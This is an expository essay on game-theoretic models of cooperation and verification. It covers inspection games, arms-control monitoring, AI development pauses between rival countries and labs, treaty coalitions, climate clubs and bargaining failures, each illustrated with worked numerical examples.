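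The same idea works in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose both rivals watch for a warning sign, such as unexplained activity at a weapons plant. The sign appears in 10% of rounds when both hold back and in 60% of rounds when one races. After a warning, both race for four rounds, then return to restraint. At a discount factor of 0.9, a rival that cheats gains 2 at once but can expect to lose about 2.4 from the punishment, so neither cheats. With only three rounds of punishment, the expected loss would be 1.96, slightly too little to deter cheating.

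Since neither cheats, every warning is a false alarm, and both rivals know it. They still have to race after each one, because if they ignored warnings, either could cheat without being punished. The agreement is worth about 25 to each of them, compared with 30 if there were no false alarms and 10 if they always raced. False alarms take away nearly a quarter of the possible gain from restraint. The grim trigger would be worse, because the first false alarm would end restraint for good, and the agreement would be worth only 20.5.

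Patience doesn't solve this problem. If the warning appears with probability a when both hold back and b when one races, and any punishment falls on both equally, each rival can average at most

3 − 2a/(b − a)

per round. In the example this is 2.6, however patient the rivals are. Reducing false alarms to 2% would raise it to 2.93. At the other extreme, if false alarms rose above about 24%, rivals with a discount factor of 0.9 could not sustain restraint with this kind of punishment at all.

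It also helps if the warning shows which side is under suspicion. That side can then do penance for one round, in which the pair gets a total of 5 instead of the 2 they get when both race.

### Why inspectors and cheats are unpredictable

Better information usually requires inspection, and inspectors have their own incentives. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) begins with ticket checks on public transport in Munich. If inspectors checked everybody, everybody would pay and the checks would waste money, but if they stopped checking, nobody would pay and checks would be worthwhile again. No fixed pair of choices is stable, so in equilibrium passengers choose at random whether to pay and inspectors choose at random whether to check.

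Each side must act with probabilities that leave the other indifferent between its two options. Suppose the fare is 3, the fine is 60 and each check costs 1.5. Passengers are indifferent between paying and dodging when the chance of a check is 3/60, or 5%. The inspector is indifferent between checking and not checking when the share of dodgers is 1.5/60, or 2.5%, because the average fine collected per check then equals the cost of the check.

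The rate of violation therefore depends on the inspector's costs and gains. Doubling the fare would double the number of checks but leave the share of dodgers unchanged. Doubling the fine instead would halve both the number of checks and the share of dodgers.

Avenhaus reports that the Munich figures roughly fit the formula for checks. The formula for dodging fit less well. It implies that fines should cover the cost of the inspectors, but the city treasurer complained in 1997 that they covered only about half of it. Avenhaus suggests that habitual dodgers recognised the inspectors and got away before a check.

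An arms inspector doesn't keep the fine, which changes the result. Suppose a state gains 2 from an undetected violation and loses 6 from a detected one. It complies if the chance of detection is above 2/(2 + 6), or 25%. If inspecting costs nothing, the inspector always inspects and the state always complies.

False alarms bring the randomness back. If the state always complied, an inspection could produce only false alarms, so the inspector would rather skip it, and then the state would cheat. Let α be the chance of a false alarm, h its cost to the inspector, D the chance of detecting a real violation, and B the benefit to the inspector of catching one instead of missing it. In equilibrium, the state cheats with probability

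αh/(αh + DB).

With α = 5%, h = 1, D = 50% and B = 4, this is about 2.4%. The state's penalty does not appear in the formula. If a false alarm also lowers the state's payoff by 1, raising the penalty from 6 to 14 cuts the frequency of inspections from 51% to 25%, but the state cheats just as often.

The inspector can do better by committing to a policy in advance. If the Munich authority could bind itself to check slightly more than 5% of passengers, every passenger who weighed the odds would pay, and the authority's net income would barely change. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this leadership in *Inspection games*. In Avenhaus's arms control version, the inspector always inspects and announces how sensitive its alarm will be. It does best to make the alarm just sensitive enough that the state is willing to comply. Violations stop, but false alarms continue, as they do in the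 self-policing cartel.

The timing of inspections matters too. Avenhaus considers a facility where an inspection at the end of each year always reveals any violation. The state gains more from a violation the longer it lasts. If a full year of cheating is worth 10, the state must lose more than 10 from being caught to be deterred. One extra inspection in the middle of the year lowers that threshold to 5, provided it never misses a violation or raises a false alarm. If the extra inspection misses half of all violations, it should take place a third of the way through the year, and the state must lose at least 6.7 from being caught.

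For some violations, discovery is also useless after a certain point. *Timely inspection and deterrence* models this as a critical time, the longest a violation can go undetected without defeating the purpose of the agreement.

### What inspectors can give away

The expense of inspecting an army is usually a minor drawback. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the larger one is the information an inspection reveals. An inspector who confirms that a military base contains no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it.

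In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state might arm, and a second state monitors it and might respond with war or by arming itself. An agreement spares both states the losses from conflict, and the monitoring state can offer the other a share of the gains in return for not arming. Monitoring must reveal enough to deter secret arming, which Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement. They call the other condition the security requirement: monitoring must not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement.

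Suppose two states divide a benefit of 1 in each period and have a discount factor of 0.9, so the stream is worth 10. Conflict now would leave the monitoring state with 5 and the other with 3, and destroy 2. A secret weapons programme would cost the other state 0.1 a period and have a 30% chance of success in each. Success would be obvious to everyone and raise the value of that state's position from 3 to 8. In Coe and Vaynman's formula, an agreement can deter this programme if the monitoring state has at least a 56% chance of detecting each attempt that has not yet succeeded.

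If inspections revealed only whether the state was arming, the two sides could always find a workable agreement. However tempting cheating was, they could give inspectors enough access to deter it, and they would never need perfect detection.

Inspections could also help the monitoring state in a conflict, at the other state's expense. If they raise its value from conflict above about 5.6, no division of the benefit satisfies both states. Under any division, either the monitoring state does better by attacking with what it has learned, or the other state does better by expelling the inspectors and arming. Detection must also improve, to about 69% at that limit, because a state weakened by inspections has more to gain from new weapons.

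Coe and Vaynman then look for this trade-off in three historical settings. One is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but went on obstructing inspectors. The inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the Special Security Office, which was responsible for hiding the weapons programmes. The office also protected Saddam, and the United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Most American officials mistook this security precaution for evidence that Iraq had weapons to hide.

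Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could reveal a violation in time. But civilian factories could quickly switch to making military aircraft, and checking limits on aircraft and troops would have required inspections. Britain resisted inspections partly because they would have exposed its low military stocks, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of this, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

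In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could use satellites to check limits on missiles in fixed silos without sending inspectors. Mobile intermediate-range missiles were harder to track. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time, but later decided it couldn't accept its own proposal because of what Soviet inspectors might see. The two sides eventually agreed on narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

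The three arms races account for almost 40% of all military spending in the past two centuries. That figure measures the size of the races, not how much of the spending the trade-off caused. Coe and Vaynman also chose the cases themselves, although they included successful agreements as well as failures. The comparison between warships and aircraft is especially useful because the same governments negotiated over both in the same period and reached agreement only where they didn't need inspectors.

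Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off to be milder between open societies, where outsiders can learn more without inspections. Better sensors help for the same reason. A third party could inspect and report only whether a state was complying, but the states would have to trust it to report violations and to keep everything else secret. They have some reason to doubt that secrecy, because American intelligence reportedly infiltrated the United Nations inspection team in Iraq.

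### A pause that becomes harder to police

The amount of monitoring an agreement needs can also change while everybody complies. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries, one six months ahead of the other, that agree to pause developing advanced AI. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader, but learning from the leader gets harder as the gap closes. If only the leader stopped, the follower would therefore need 12 months to catch up instead of six.

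Both countries agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The gap in capability stays the same, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power used for research doubles its speed, so a secret programme's research would double in speed with each year of delay. A follower that starts cheating 12 months into the pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that starts after 24 months needs 5.7.

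The countries play a prisoner's dilemma with T = 3.2, R = 2.5, P = 1 and S = 0.6. Monitoring reveals a secret advance at an average rate of m times a month. If the compliant country finds out before the cheat catches up, it restarts its own programme and both get 1. If it finds out too late, the cheat gets 3.2. With w months in which to respond, the chance of finding out too late is e^(−mw). Cheating therefore doesn't pay when

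3.2e^(−mw) + (1 − e^(−mw)) ≤ 2.5,

or when mw is at least 0.383. As w shrinks, m has to grow.

Each country pays 27m for monitoring, where m is the monthly rate of findings. Mutual restraint gives each country 1.5 more than mutual racing, so neither will pay for a rate above 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. At that rate, the countries need at least 6.89 months in which to respond.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Findings needed per month | Payoff after paying for monitoring |
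|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops holding after month 18.9, when the follower's catch-up time falls to 6.89 months, even though nobody has cheated and the visible gap between the countries has not changed. Enough monitoring could still deter cheating, but each country would lose more from the monitoring than it gains from restraint.

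Gan also calculates how long the agreement would last under other conditions:

| Change to the example | Last month at which the agreement holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never holds |
| Restarting development takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |

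Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both sides. In this example, it reduces the risk of catastrophe under mutual restraint from 10% to 6.8%, and the agreement then needs only 5.44 months in which to respond. With monitoring at half the cost, the game stops applying at month 31.8, because from then on the pause is due to end before a cheat could catch up. This does not mean that cooperation fails at that month.

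When rivals are more evenly matched, the follower can catch up sooner. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would hold at the original monitoring cost. If monitoring cost half as much, an agreement could at least begin.

Gan presents the calibration as illustrative. The size of the lead and the catch-up time come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and there is no evidence for how much the countries value survival or control. The dates also depend on the assumed dangers. If racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, as in Gan's simulation of the scenario, and the pause carries 2.3%, the leader would at first rather let a cheat overtake it than restart the race. Its threat to restart the race becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and the agreement holds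 only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

The model also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. In the calibration, though, the leader still reaches the final level of AI first, at month 39.6, even if it waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats from the start. The result therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country can use it before the race is over.

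Monitoring that is just enough to deter cheating would still let a country that cheated anyway succeed 68% of the time. Reducing this to 10% at the start of the pause would take about 0.19 findings a month, and each country would lose about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the agreement. Gan also assumes that every finding is true. False alarms would add the losses that Green and Porter's cartel faces.

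### Checking limits on AI computing

Proposals for checking such a pause borrow heavily from nuclear arms control. Gan gives the example of Plan A, a 2026 proposal by Larsen and colleagues at the AI Futures Project for an agreement between the United States and China. Each side would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Training runs could take place only in audited clusters, and research would be open to scrutiny. The pause would last five years, far longer than the 18.9 months in Gan's main example.

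A 1989 American assessment of nuclear verification, which Gan cites, separates three tasks: collecting information, judging whether a violation matters, and responding in time. Counting chips addresses only part of the first task. Gan also cites Baker (2023), who draws on nuclear verification and stresses fast detection and rules that negotiators can update as the technology changes. Gan's model does not address the technical question of how well chip counts, training records and inspections would work for AI.

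Coe and Vaynman's argument suggests that the difficulty would lie in checking how a data centre is used without exposing its secrets. A large data centre, like a battleship, is hard to hide. But the same chips can serve customers, do safety research or train a more capable model, so an inspector also needs to know what the chips are doing, much as inspectors in the 1930s would have needed to know what an aircraft factory was making. Access close enough to reveal this could also expose trade secrets or military work. Gan's monitoring cost covers only resources and leaves out this danger, while Coe and Vaynman include the danger but treat the budget for inspections as negligible.

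A cap on the total number of chips would be easier to check, because inspectors would not need to know what each chip was doing. It would also stop the follower's catch-up time from shrinking, which in Gan's account happens only because computing power grows. But it would limit every civilian use of the chips too. Coe and Vaynman point out that the interwar powers could similarly have banned all mechanised vehicles, including civilian ones. Violations would have been easier to spot, but the powers would have had to give up cars and tractors.

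## What if there are many racers, or some stay outside?

When many rivals are racing, an agreement with no outside enforcer usually attracts only a few of them, unless it penalises those who stay out. A country that never signs breaks no promise, so inspections can't find it in violation. It still benefits when the others leave more fish in the sea or build fewer weapons, which economists call free-riding. Free-riding is less of a problem between two rivals, because there is no agreement unless both sign.

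### Why only three countries sign

In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) studied treaties that no third party can enforce. The FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, has published a simple version of his model that applies equally to pollution, fishing and crop pests.

There are n identical countries, and each chooses an amount of restraint, q. Every unit is worth b to each country, including the one that provides it. The cost to the provider rises with the square of its own restraint. If Q is the restraint of all the countries together, each country's payoff is

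bQ − cq²/2.

A country acting alone adds restraint until the marginal cost reaches b, its own benefit per unit, so it provides q = b/c. If all n countries choose together, they count the benefit to everyone, nb, and each provides nb/c. In a coalition of k countries that maximises its members' total payoff, each member provides kb/c, while each outsider still provides b/c.

It is easiest to measure restraint in units of b/c and payoffs in units of b²/c. Suppose one of the k members leaves. It cuts its own restraint from k to 1, which saves it (k² − 1)/2 in costs but loses it k − 1 in benefits. The other k − 1 members now have one country fewer to provide for, so each cuts its restraint by 1, which costs the leaver another k − 1. The net gain from leaving is

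(k² − 1)/2 − 2(k − 1) = (k − 1)(k − 3)/2.

This is zero for a coalition of three and positive for anything larger, so no coalition of more than three can last, however many countries there are. At exactly three, a member does equally well either way, and the model assumes that it stays. With ten countries, the payoffs are:

| Members | Each member | Each outsider | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.5 | 9.5 |
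| 2 | 10 | 11.5 | 11.2 |
| 3 | 11.5 | 15.5 | 14.3 |
| 4 | 14 | 21.5 | 18.5 |
| 7 | 27.5 | 51.5 | 34.7 |
| 9 | 41.5 | 81.5 | 45.5 |
| 10 | 50 | – | 50 |

A fourth country would get 14 by joining but gets 15.5 by staying out, so the coalition stops growing at three. It closes about 12% of the gap between no agreement and full cooperation. With 100 countries, a coalition of three would close only about 0.1%.

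When a country leaves, the remaining members punish it by doing less themselves. The threat is credible because doing less is then in their own interest, but it is weak. A country that left a coalition of all ten would still gain 31.5 after the other nine responded. Those nine could threaten to abandon the treaty altogether, but that would leave them with 9.5 each instead of 41.5, so the leaver has little reason to believe them. Barrett also modelled the treaty as a repeated game whose punishments must survive renegotiation, and again found that treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource.

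The number three depends on the formulas for costs and benefits. The FAO text gives one variant in which only two countries sign and another in which none do. In a third variant, where extra restraint brings smaller and smaller benefits, anywhere from none to all may sign. But when there are many countries, most sign only if full cooperation would gain them very little.

The model doesn't determine which three countries sign, and each would rather be among the seven that don't. Differences between countries help settle this, because some gain more from an agreement than others. Large countries also restrain themselves more without any agreement, because they keep more of the benefit. Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calculates that if countries differ only in size, the world's average carbon price without cooperation is about 12% of the efficient price. With ten equal countries, it would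 be 10%.

Nordhaus also lets several coalitions form at once. Ten identical countries then split into five pairs, and total restraint is double what it would be without any agreement. In Barrett's units, each country gets 18, more than the average of 14.3 with a single coalition of three but far below the 50 it would get under full cooperation.

### Waiting for enough signatures

A treaty can discourage free-riding by taking effect only when enough countries have ratified it. This is an assurance contract with more parties. If the treaty needs all ten countries, one that refuses gets 9.5 instead of 50, so each wants to sign if it expects the rest to. If the treaty needs seven, each of the seven members gets 27.5, and none can leave without ending the treaty. This closes 62% of the gap in average payoff between no treaty and one that all ten join. But the three outsiders get 51.5 each, so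 countries are likely to hold out, hoping to be one of the three.

The members must also be willing to let the treaty fail. Suppose nine countries have signed a treaty that needs ten, and the tenth refuses. The nine get 9.5 each if the treaty lapses, but 41.5 each if they rewrite it to require only nine. If the tenth country foresees the rewrite, it can refuse to sign and collect 81.5.

### Penalties on outsiders

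Members can also make staying out more expensive. Suppose each member imposes a penalty of t on every outsider, for example by restricting trade. Leaving a coalition of k countries then costs an extra t(k − 1), so a member stays as long as

k ≤ 3 + 2t.

A penalty of 1 from each member supports a coalition of five, and a penalty of 3.5 supports all ten. Larger coalitions are more tempting to leave, but they also have more members to impose the penalty.

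This assumes that members lose nothing by imposing penalties. Suppose instead that the penalty is 4 and that each member loses 1 for every outsider it penalises. In a coalition of two, each member would have eight outsiders to penalise and would get 2, compared with 9.5 under no agreement, so nobody would want to start one. If the treaty takes effect only once five countries have signed, each member has only five outsiders to penalise and gets 12.5. The penalty then makes every other country better off joining.

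The members must still carry out the penalty. If all nine members penalize a single holdout, it gets 45.5, so it would rather join and get 50. If one member quietly keeps trading with it, the holdout gets 49.5 and still prefers to join. If two do, it gets 53.5 and stays out. All nine members gain if the holdout joins, but each would prefer to leave the penalizing to the others.

A threat to penalise outsiders is most credible when the country imposing the penalty benefits from doing so. Otherwise the treaty must also punish members who fail to impose the penalty. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, argues that a climate treaty must enforce both participation and compliance, but warns that trade restrictions strong enough to do so may lack credibility and legitimacy.

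### Climate clubs

Nordhaus proposes a climate club whose members gain from penalizing non-members. Members keep their domestic carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. A small tariff usually benefits the importing country, because foreign sellers lower their prices to absorb part of it.

Most earlier proposals would have taxed imports according to the carbon emitted in making them. Nordhaus finds that such taxes do little to persuade countries to join, because much of a country's pollution comes from things it doesn't export. For example, coal-fired power stations are a major source of American emissions, but the United States exports less than 1% of its electricity.

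In one of his examples, the United States considers joining a club of the other high-income countries with a carbon price of $25 a ton. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out if the club had no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off if the club charged a 4% tariff on imports from non-members. Most of that change comes from the $36.7 billion the United States would gain by charging the tariff itself. This gain disappears as the remaining countries join, so a club of all countries depends on the harm its tariffs would do to a country that left.

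Nordhaus simulated the choices of 15 regions that cover the world, for 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff. He looked for coalitions that no group of regions could gain by joining or leaving together. Without a tariff, no region joined at any carbon price. At a price of $25, nine joined with a tariff of 1%, and a tariff of 3% was enough to achieve all the possible gains from cooperation. At $50, it took a tariff of about 5% to achieve nearly all of them. Canada joined in 88% of the combinations with a tariff and the European Union in 83%, but India joined in only 53% and South Africa, whose economy is carbon-intensive, in 45%.

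Demanding too much can backfire. At a target carbon price of $100, some regions stayed out of the club even with a 10% tariff, the highest that Nordhaus tested. With medium tariffs, the $100 target produced a lower average carbon price than the $50 target did. Most regions preferred to pay the tariff, which applied to little of their trade because the club had few members.

These figures come from a single-period model that uses 2011 data and assumes outsiders don't retaliate. Nordhaus wants countries to amend international trade law to allow the tariffs and forbid retaliation. Without such a rule, outsiders could impose their own tariffs, and the club's members might no longer gain from enforcing theirs.

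He also rules out payments between members, because they can make a coalition unstable. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally and any two can change the terms. Two of them can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then offer one of the others a better deal, and the bargaining can continue indefinitely.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits CFCs and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Barrett (1999) counts protecting the ozone layer among the international problems that resemble a prisoner's dilemma in their basic form. The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 states, together accounting for two thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Its trade penalties required members to stop importing the chemicals from non-members, and later to stop exporting to them. It also provided for bans on products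 containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators.

The import ban was in the members' own interest. Without it, factories could have moved to a country outside the treaty and sold CFCs back to the members, which would have undercut the members' producers and undone their cuts. The protocol also allowed members to trade with a non-member they found to be following the rules, so the penalty applied only to non-members that kept polluting.

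Every member of the United Nations has since joined. The trade restrictions were probably not the only reason, because industry developed substitutes for CFCs at moderate cost, which made joining cheaper. But Nordhaus cites a wider review by Barrett, which found that few treaties on such problems get countries to do much more than they would have done anyway. Those that succeed include penalties in a separate area, such as trade restrictions. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no penalty for staying out, and Nordhaus considers it a failure.

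### More firms, less safety

The number of rivals also affects how hard each one races. In the Tullock contest, each rival spends less as more join, although their total spending rises. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that adding rivals has a more dangerous effect when firms divide their resources between speed and safety. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, precautions lower the risk of doom but make a firm less likely to finish first.

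If more firms split a fixed pool of industry resources, each firm puts a larger fraction of its resources into speed. The industry then moves faster, and AGI is more likely to end in doom when it arrives. Dziuda explains that the firms cut back on safety as they try to outpace one another, in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work.

Above a certain number of firms, they keep racing even though each expects to lose from the arrival of AGI. A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose that AGI brings the winner a prize of 100 with probability 80%, and otherwise brings a doom that costs every firm 100. With two equal firms, each expects to gain 20 from AGI. With ten, each expects to lose 12. But a firm that withdraws while the others carry on loses 20 on average, because it faces the same doom without a chance of the prize. With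 these numbers, the firms expect to lose once there are more than four of them. (In the full model the risk of doom also rises with the number of firms.)

Below that critical number, giving each firm more resources can make AGI safer because the firms spend some of them on safety. Above it, more resources increase the risk. A limit on computing power could therefore reduce the risk in an industry with many firms but increase it in one with few. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that mergers or a cautious public competitor can sometimes help.

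They are more optimistic than Fudenberg and Koh about restraint by one firm. In their model, if one firm credibly commits to moving slowly and investing in safety, its rivals slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a rival that is level with the slowing firm may keep racing anyway. The disagreement depends on whether competitors race less when they have less to fear from each other.

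### What drives each lab to race

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates a lab's reasons for racing and estimates the size of each. In the paper, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making their AI more capable. A larger share brings advanced AI sooner but also increases the danger. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all three.

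Arriving a month sooner raises a lab's payoff by 0.25% because it gets the money earlier, and by another 2.5% because it is more likely to win a commercial prize. The extra danger reduces its payoff, but two thirds of the total loss falls on the other two labs. Each lab therefore keeps speeding up until saving another month adds about 8.3% to the hazard summed over the whole development period, which is three times the lab's own gain of 2.75%. If one rule set the pace for all three, no lab could get ahead and they would count all the danger, so they would stop speeding up once saving another month added 0.25%.

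| Reason for racing | Contribution, % a month |
|---|---|
| Getting the payoff sooner | 0.25 |
| Leaving part of the danger to other labs | 0.50 |
| Contest for the prize | 7.5 |

The contest looks dominant, but its contribution would be only 2.5 if each lab counted all the danger that its own research added. Gan calculates what would happen if one or both of the last two reasons disappeared:

| | Computing power spent on capability | Probability of catastrophe |
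|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 12% |
| One rule for all labs | 0.06% | 6% |

Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap in risk between the first row and the last. Removing it after the labs already count all the danger they add closes only the remaining 39%, so the average is 65%. If the race has a 25% probability of catastrophe, the average falls to 44%, and the danger that labs leave to others becomes the larger cause.

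These figures do not show that real labs race mainly for a prize. Gan assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, then sets the contest's strength at the level that would produce that choice. The 75% risk and the race's 18-month length come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the risk were below about 12%, the first two reasons would make labs race harder than Gan assumes, even without the contest. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers give median probabilities of 5% to 10%, but he argues that the risk in a full-speed race should be higher than these general estimates.

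Gan also finds that more labs make the race more dangerous, but for a different reason from Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Each lab in his model has its own computing power, so a new lab takes no resources from the others, but it adds another rival to beat and another party to share the loss. Two labs would devote 11% of their computing power to capability research and face a 53% risk of catastrophe. Four would devote 95%, the most the model allows, and face an 81% risk. These figures assume that the number of labs doesn't affect the total danger at a given pace. If each new lab adds its own danger instead, individual labs may slow down as others enter, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up to five labs.

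One lab's restraint helps, but much less than a rule for all three. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two reduce their capability research from 50% to 35% of their computing power. The risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction the rule would achieve. But if the prize were smaller compared with what every surviving lab keeps, a slight slowdown by one lab would make the others speed up.

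In the model, labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule if each published every discovery immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and each lab's research would bring the benefits and the danger forward equally for all of them. But publishing even slightly late or keeping some research private would restore some of the advantage of racing. The discoveries would also reach rivals abroad that Gan's model leaves out, such as Chinese developers who had stayed outside an American slowdown.

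## Why do rivals fail to sign a deal that would benefit them all?

Rivals might not sign a deal even if a court would enforce it. Many deals would leave both better off, but each rival wants the one that favours it. A leader may also expect to lose its lead during a pause, and neither side can be sure how strong the other is.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon points out that fighting is costly, so there should be some peaceful settlement that both sides prefer to war. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, likens the puzzle of why they fight anyway to that of strikes, in which both sides lose money before accepting terms they could have agreed on at the start.

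The same reasoning applies to a race. Suppose the prize is worth 100, the leader has an 80% chance of winning it, and racing costs each rival 10. The leader expects 70 from racing and the laggard expects 10, so any split that gives the leader between 70 and 90 is better for both than racing. Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It is 20 wide because the rivals together save 20 by not racing. The leader would refuse an even split, because 50 is less than the 70 it expects from racing.

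The range of deals both rivals would accept can disappear if they disagree about their chances. If the leader thinks it has a 90% chance of winning and the laggard thinks it has a 35% chance, the leader will demand at least 80 and the laggard at least 25, which together is more than there is to share. Rivals who dislike risk will accept less than their average payoff from racing, which widens the range, while a leader who enjoys gambling may demand more.

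Some prizes are hard to split, such as a throne that only one prince can occupy. Fearon doubts that this often prevents a deal, because rivals can add cash or draw lots. Mafia families, for example, have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the real difficulty is getting the loser to accept the result. A lottery that gives the leader an 80% chance of the whole prize is worth 80 to the leader and 20 to the laggard, so both prefer it to racing. But a laggard that loses the draw gets nothing by accepting the result and expects 10 from racing, so it has reason to race unless a court can enforce the result.

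### When a pause helps the laggard

Enforcement is less useful if the rivals agree to pause now and divide the prize later. Suppose the laggard catches up during the pause. Each rival then has a 50% chance of winning and expects 40 from racing, so the laggard won't accept a share below 40. That leaves the leader at most 60, but it expects 70 from racing now, so it races.

The laggard loses from this too. It expects only 10 from the race and would have settled for 30. But it can't credibly promise to accept 30 later, because once it catches up it will be able to demand more.

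Powell shows that bargaining must fail in this way when the shift in power is larger than the surplus from a deal. Here the laggard's payoff from racing rises by 30 during the pause, and a deal saves only 20. A smaller shift leaves room for agreement:

| Laggard's chance of winning after the pause | Least the laggard will accept | Most the leader can get | Leader's payoff from racing now |
|---|---|---|---|
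| 20% | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| 30% | 20 | 80 | 70 |
| 40% | 30 | 70 | 70 |
| 50% | 40 | 60 | 70 |

These are the best terms the leader could hope for. If the laggard made a final offer after the pause, it would offer the leader only what the leader could get by racing at that point. The leader would then lose from any pause that helped the laggard at all.

Higher racing costs make a deal easier. If racing cost each rival 20 instead of 10, the leader would expect 60 from racing now but could get up to 70 from a deal after the laggard drew level. If the prize arrives as a stream of income, a deal is also easier when the laggard catches up more slowly, because it can give up part of its share while it is still weak.

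The leader may refuse the pause even if it is certain the laggard would comply. Fearon makes the same point about declining states, which may attack because they fear the peace they will have to accept later, not because they expect an attack. In 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Even without attacking, a stronger Russia could pursue a more aggressive policy in the Balkans at the expense of Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia could have promised restraint, but nobody could have held it to that promise once it was stronger. Fearon doesn't think this fear caused the war by itself, but it probably made Germany more willing to risk war.

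Better information doesn't solve this problem, and may even lead to conflict sooner. In the 1930s, British leaders were at first unsure how much Hitler wanted. Powell argues that as they learned more, they became more confident that they would rather fight him than give him what he wanted.

### Terms that could repair the deal

The laggard could pay the leader before the pause begins. If the leader will get 60 later, an advance payment of between 10 and 30 leaves both better off than racing. With a payment of 20, the leader ends up with 80 and the laggard with 20. If the laggard will be able to dictate terms after the pause, the payment must be between 30 and 50. But the laggard has to pay before anybody has won the prize, and a firm or state that is far behind may not have the money.

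Another solution is a freeze that preserves the lead. If the leader still has an 80% chance of winning when the freeze ends, any split that gives it between 70 and 90 remains possible. The laggard may accept such a freeze because otherwise it would get only 10. Fearon finds that a rising state can likewise gain by limiting its own growth. In the European balance of power, states that gained territory sometimes let others make compensating gains, which reduced the others' incentive to attack.

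Such a freeze must preserve the leader's chance of winning. Keeping the visible gap constant may not be enough, because growing computing power can let the laggard close that gap faster, as in Gan's model.

The rivals could also share control of the prize by developing the technology in a joint project that gives the leader 75% of the proceeds and the laggard 25%. The laggard then gains nothing by catching up, unless it can leave with what it has learned and race alone, in which case it will again demand at least 40. The project must therefore prevent either partner from leaving with the technology, or a court must be able to stop a partner that tries.

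Sharing a prize can shift power between rivals if a share helps its holder win more. In 1939, the Soviet Union demanded some small Finnish islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they feared he would use the islands to press them for more, and the Winter War followed. The leader in a technology race runs a similar risk if it shares its technology as the first instalment of a deal, because the laggard may use it to catch up and demand a larger share.

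### What each side hides

Now suppose power won't shift, but the leader doesn't know how much racing would cost the laggard. The leader thinks the cost is equally likely to be 2 or 18. A laggard with a cost of 2 will accept no less than 18, while one with a cost of 18 will accept as little as 2.

If the leader can make one final offer, it can offer 18 and keep 82 for certain. If it offers 2 instead, the laggard is equally likely to accept, which leaves the leader with 98, or to race, which leaves it with 70, for an average of 84. So the leader offers 2, and half the time they race, even though both would have preferred an 80–20 split. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that conditions like these are necessary for war but not sufficient. It compares explaining why a particular war broke out to explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

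The leader can't solve this by asking the laggard about its costs, because a laggard with a cost of 18 would claim a cost of 2 to get a better offer. In Fearon's model, costless announcements don't change the other side's demand. Before the First World War, Russia warned Germany that it would not tolerate an Austrian attack on Serbia. German leaders knew that Russia had reason to say this even if it didn't intend to fight, and the German foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

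Actions are more convincing if they would hurt a bluffer more than a rival that is ready to fight. States mobilise troops partly for this reason, but mobilising can also start a war. Likewise, the only way for a laggard to show that it is willing to race may be to start racing.

Uncertainty about costs need not prevent a deal. If both sides accept that the leader has an 80% chance of winning, an 80 to 20 split is better for both than racing, whatever racing costs them. A mediator could propose that split without knowing anything else. But a leader that could make a final offer would still prefer to gamble on offering its rival only 2, because that brings the leader 84 on average instead of 80.

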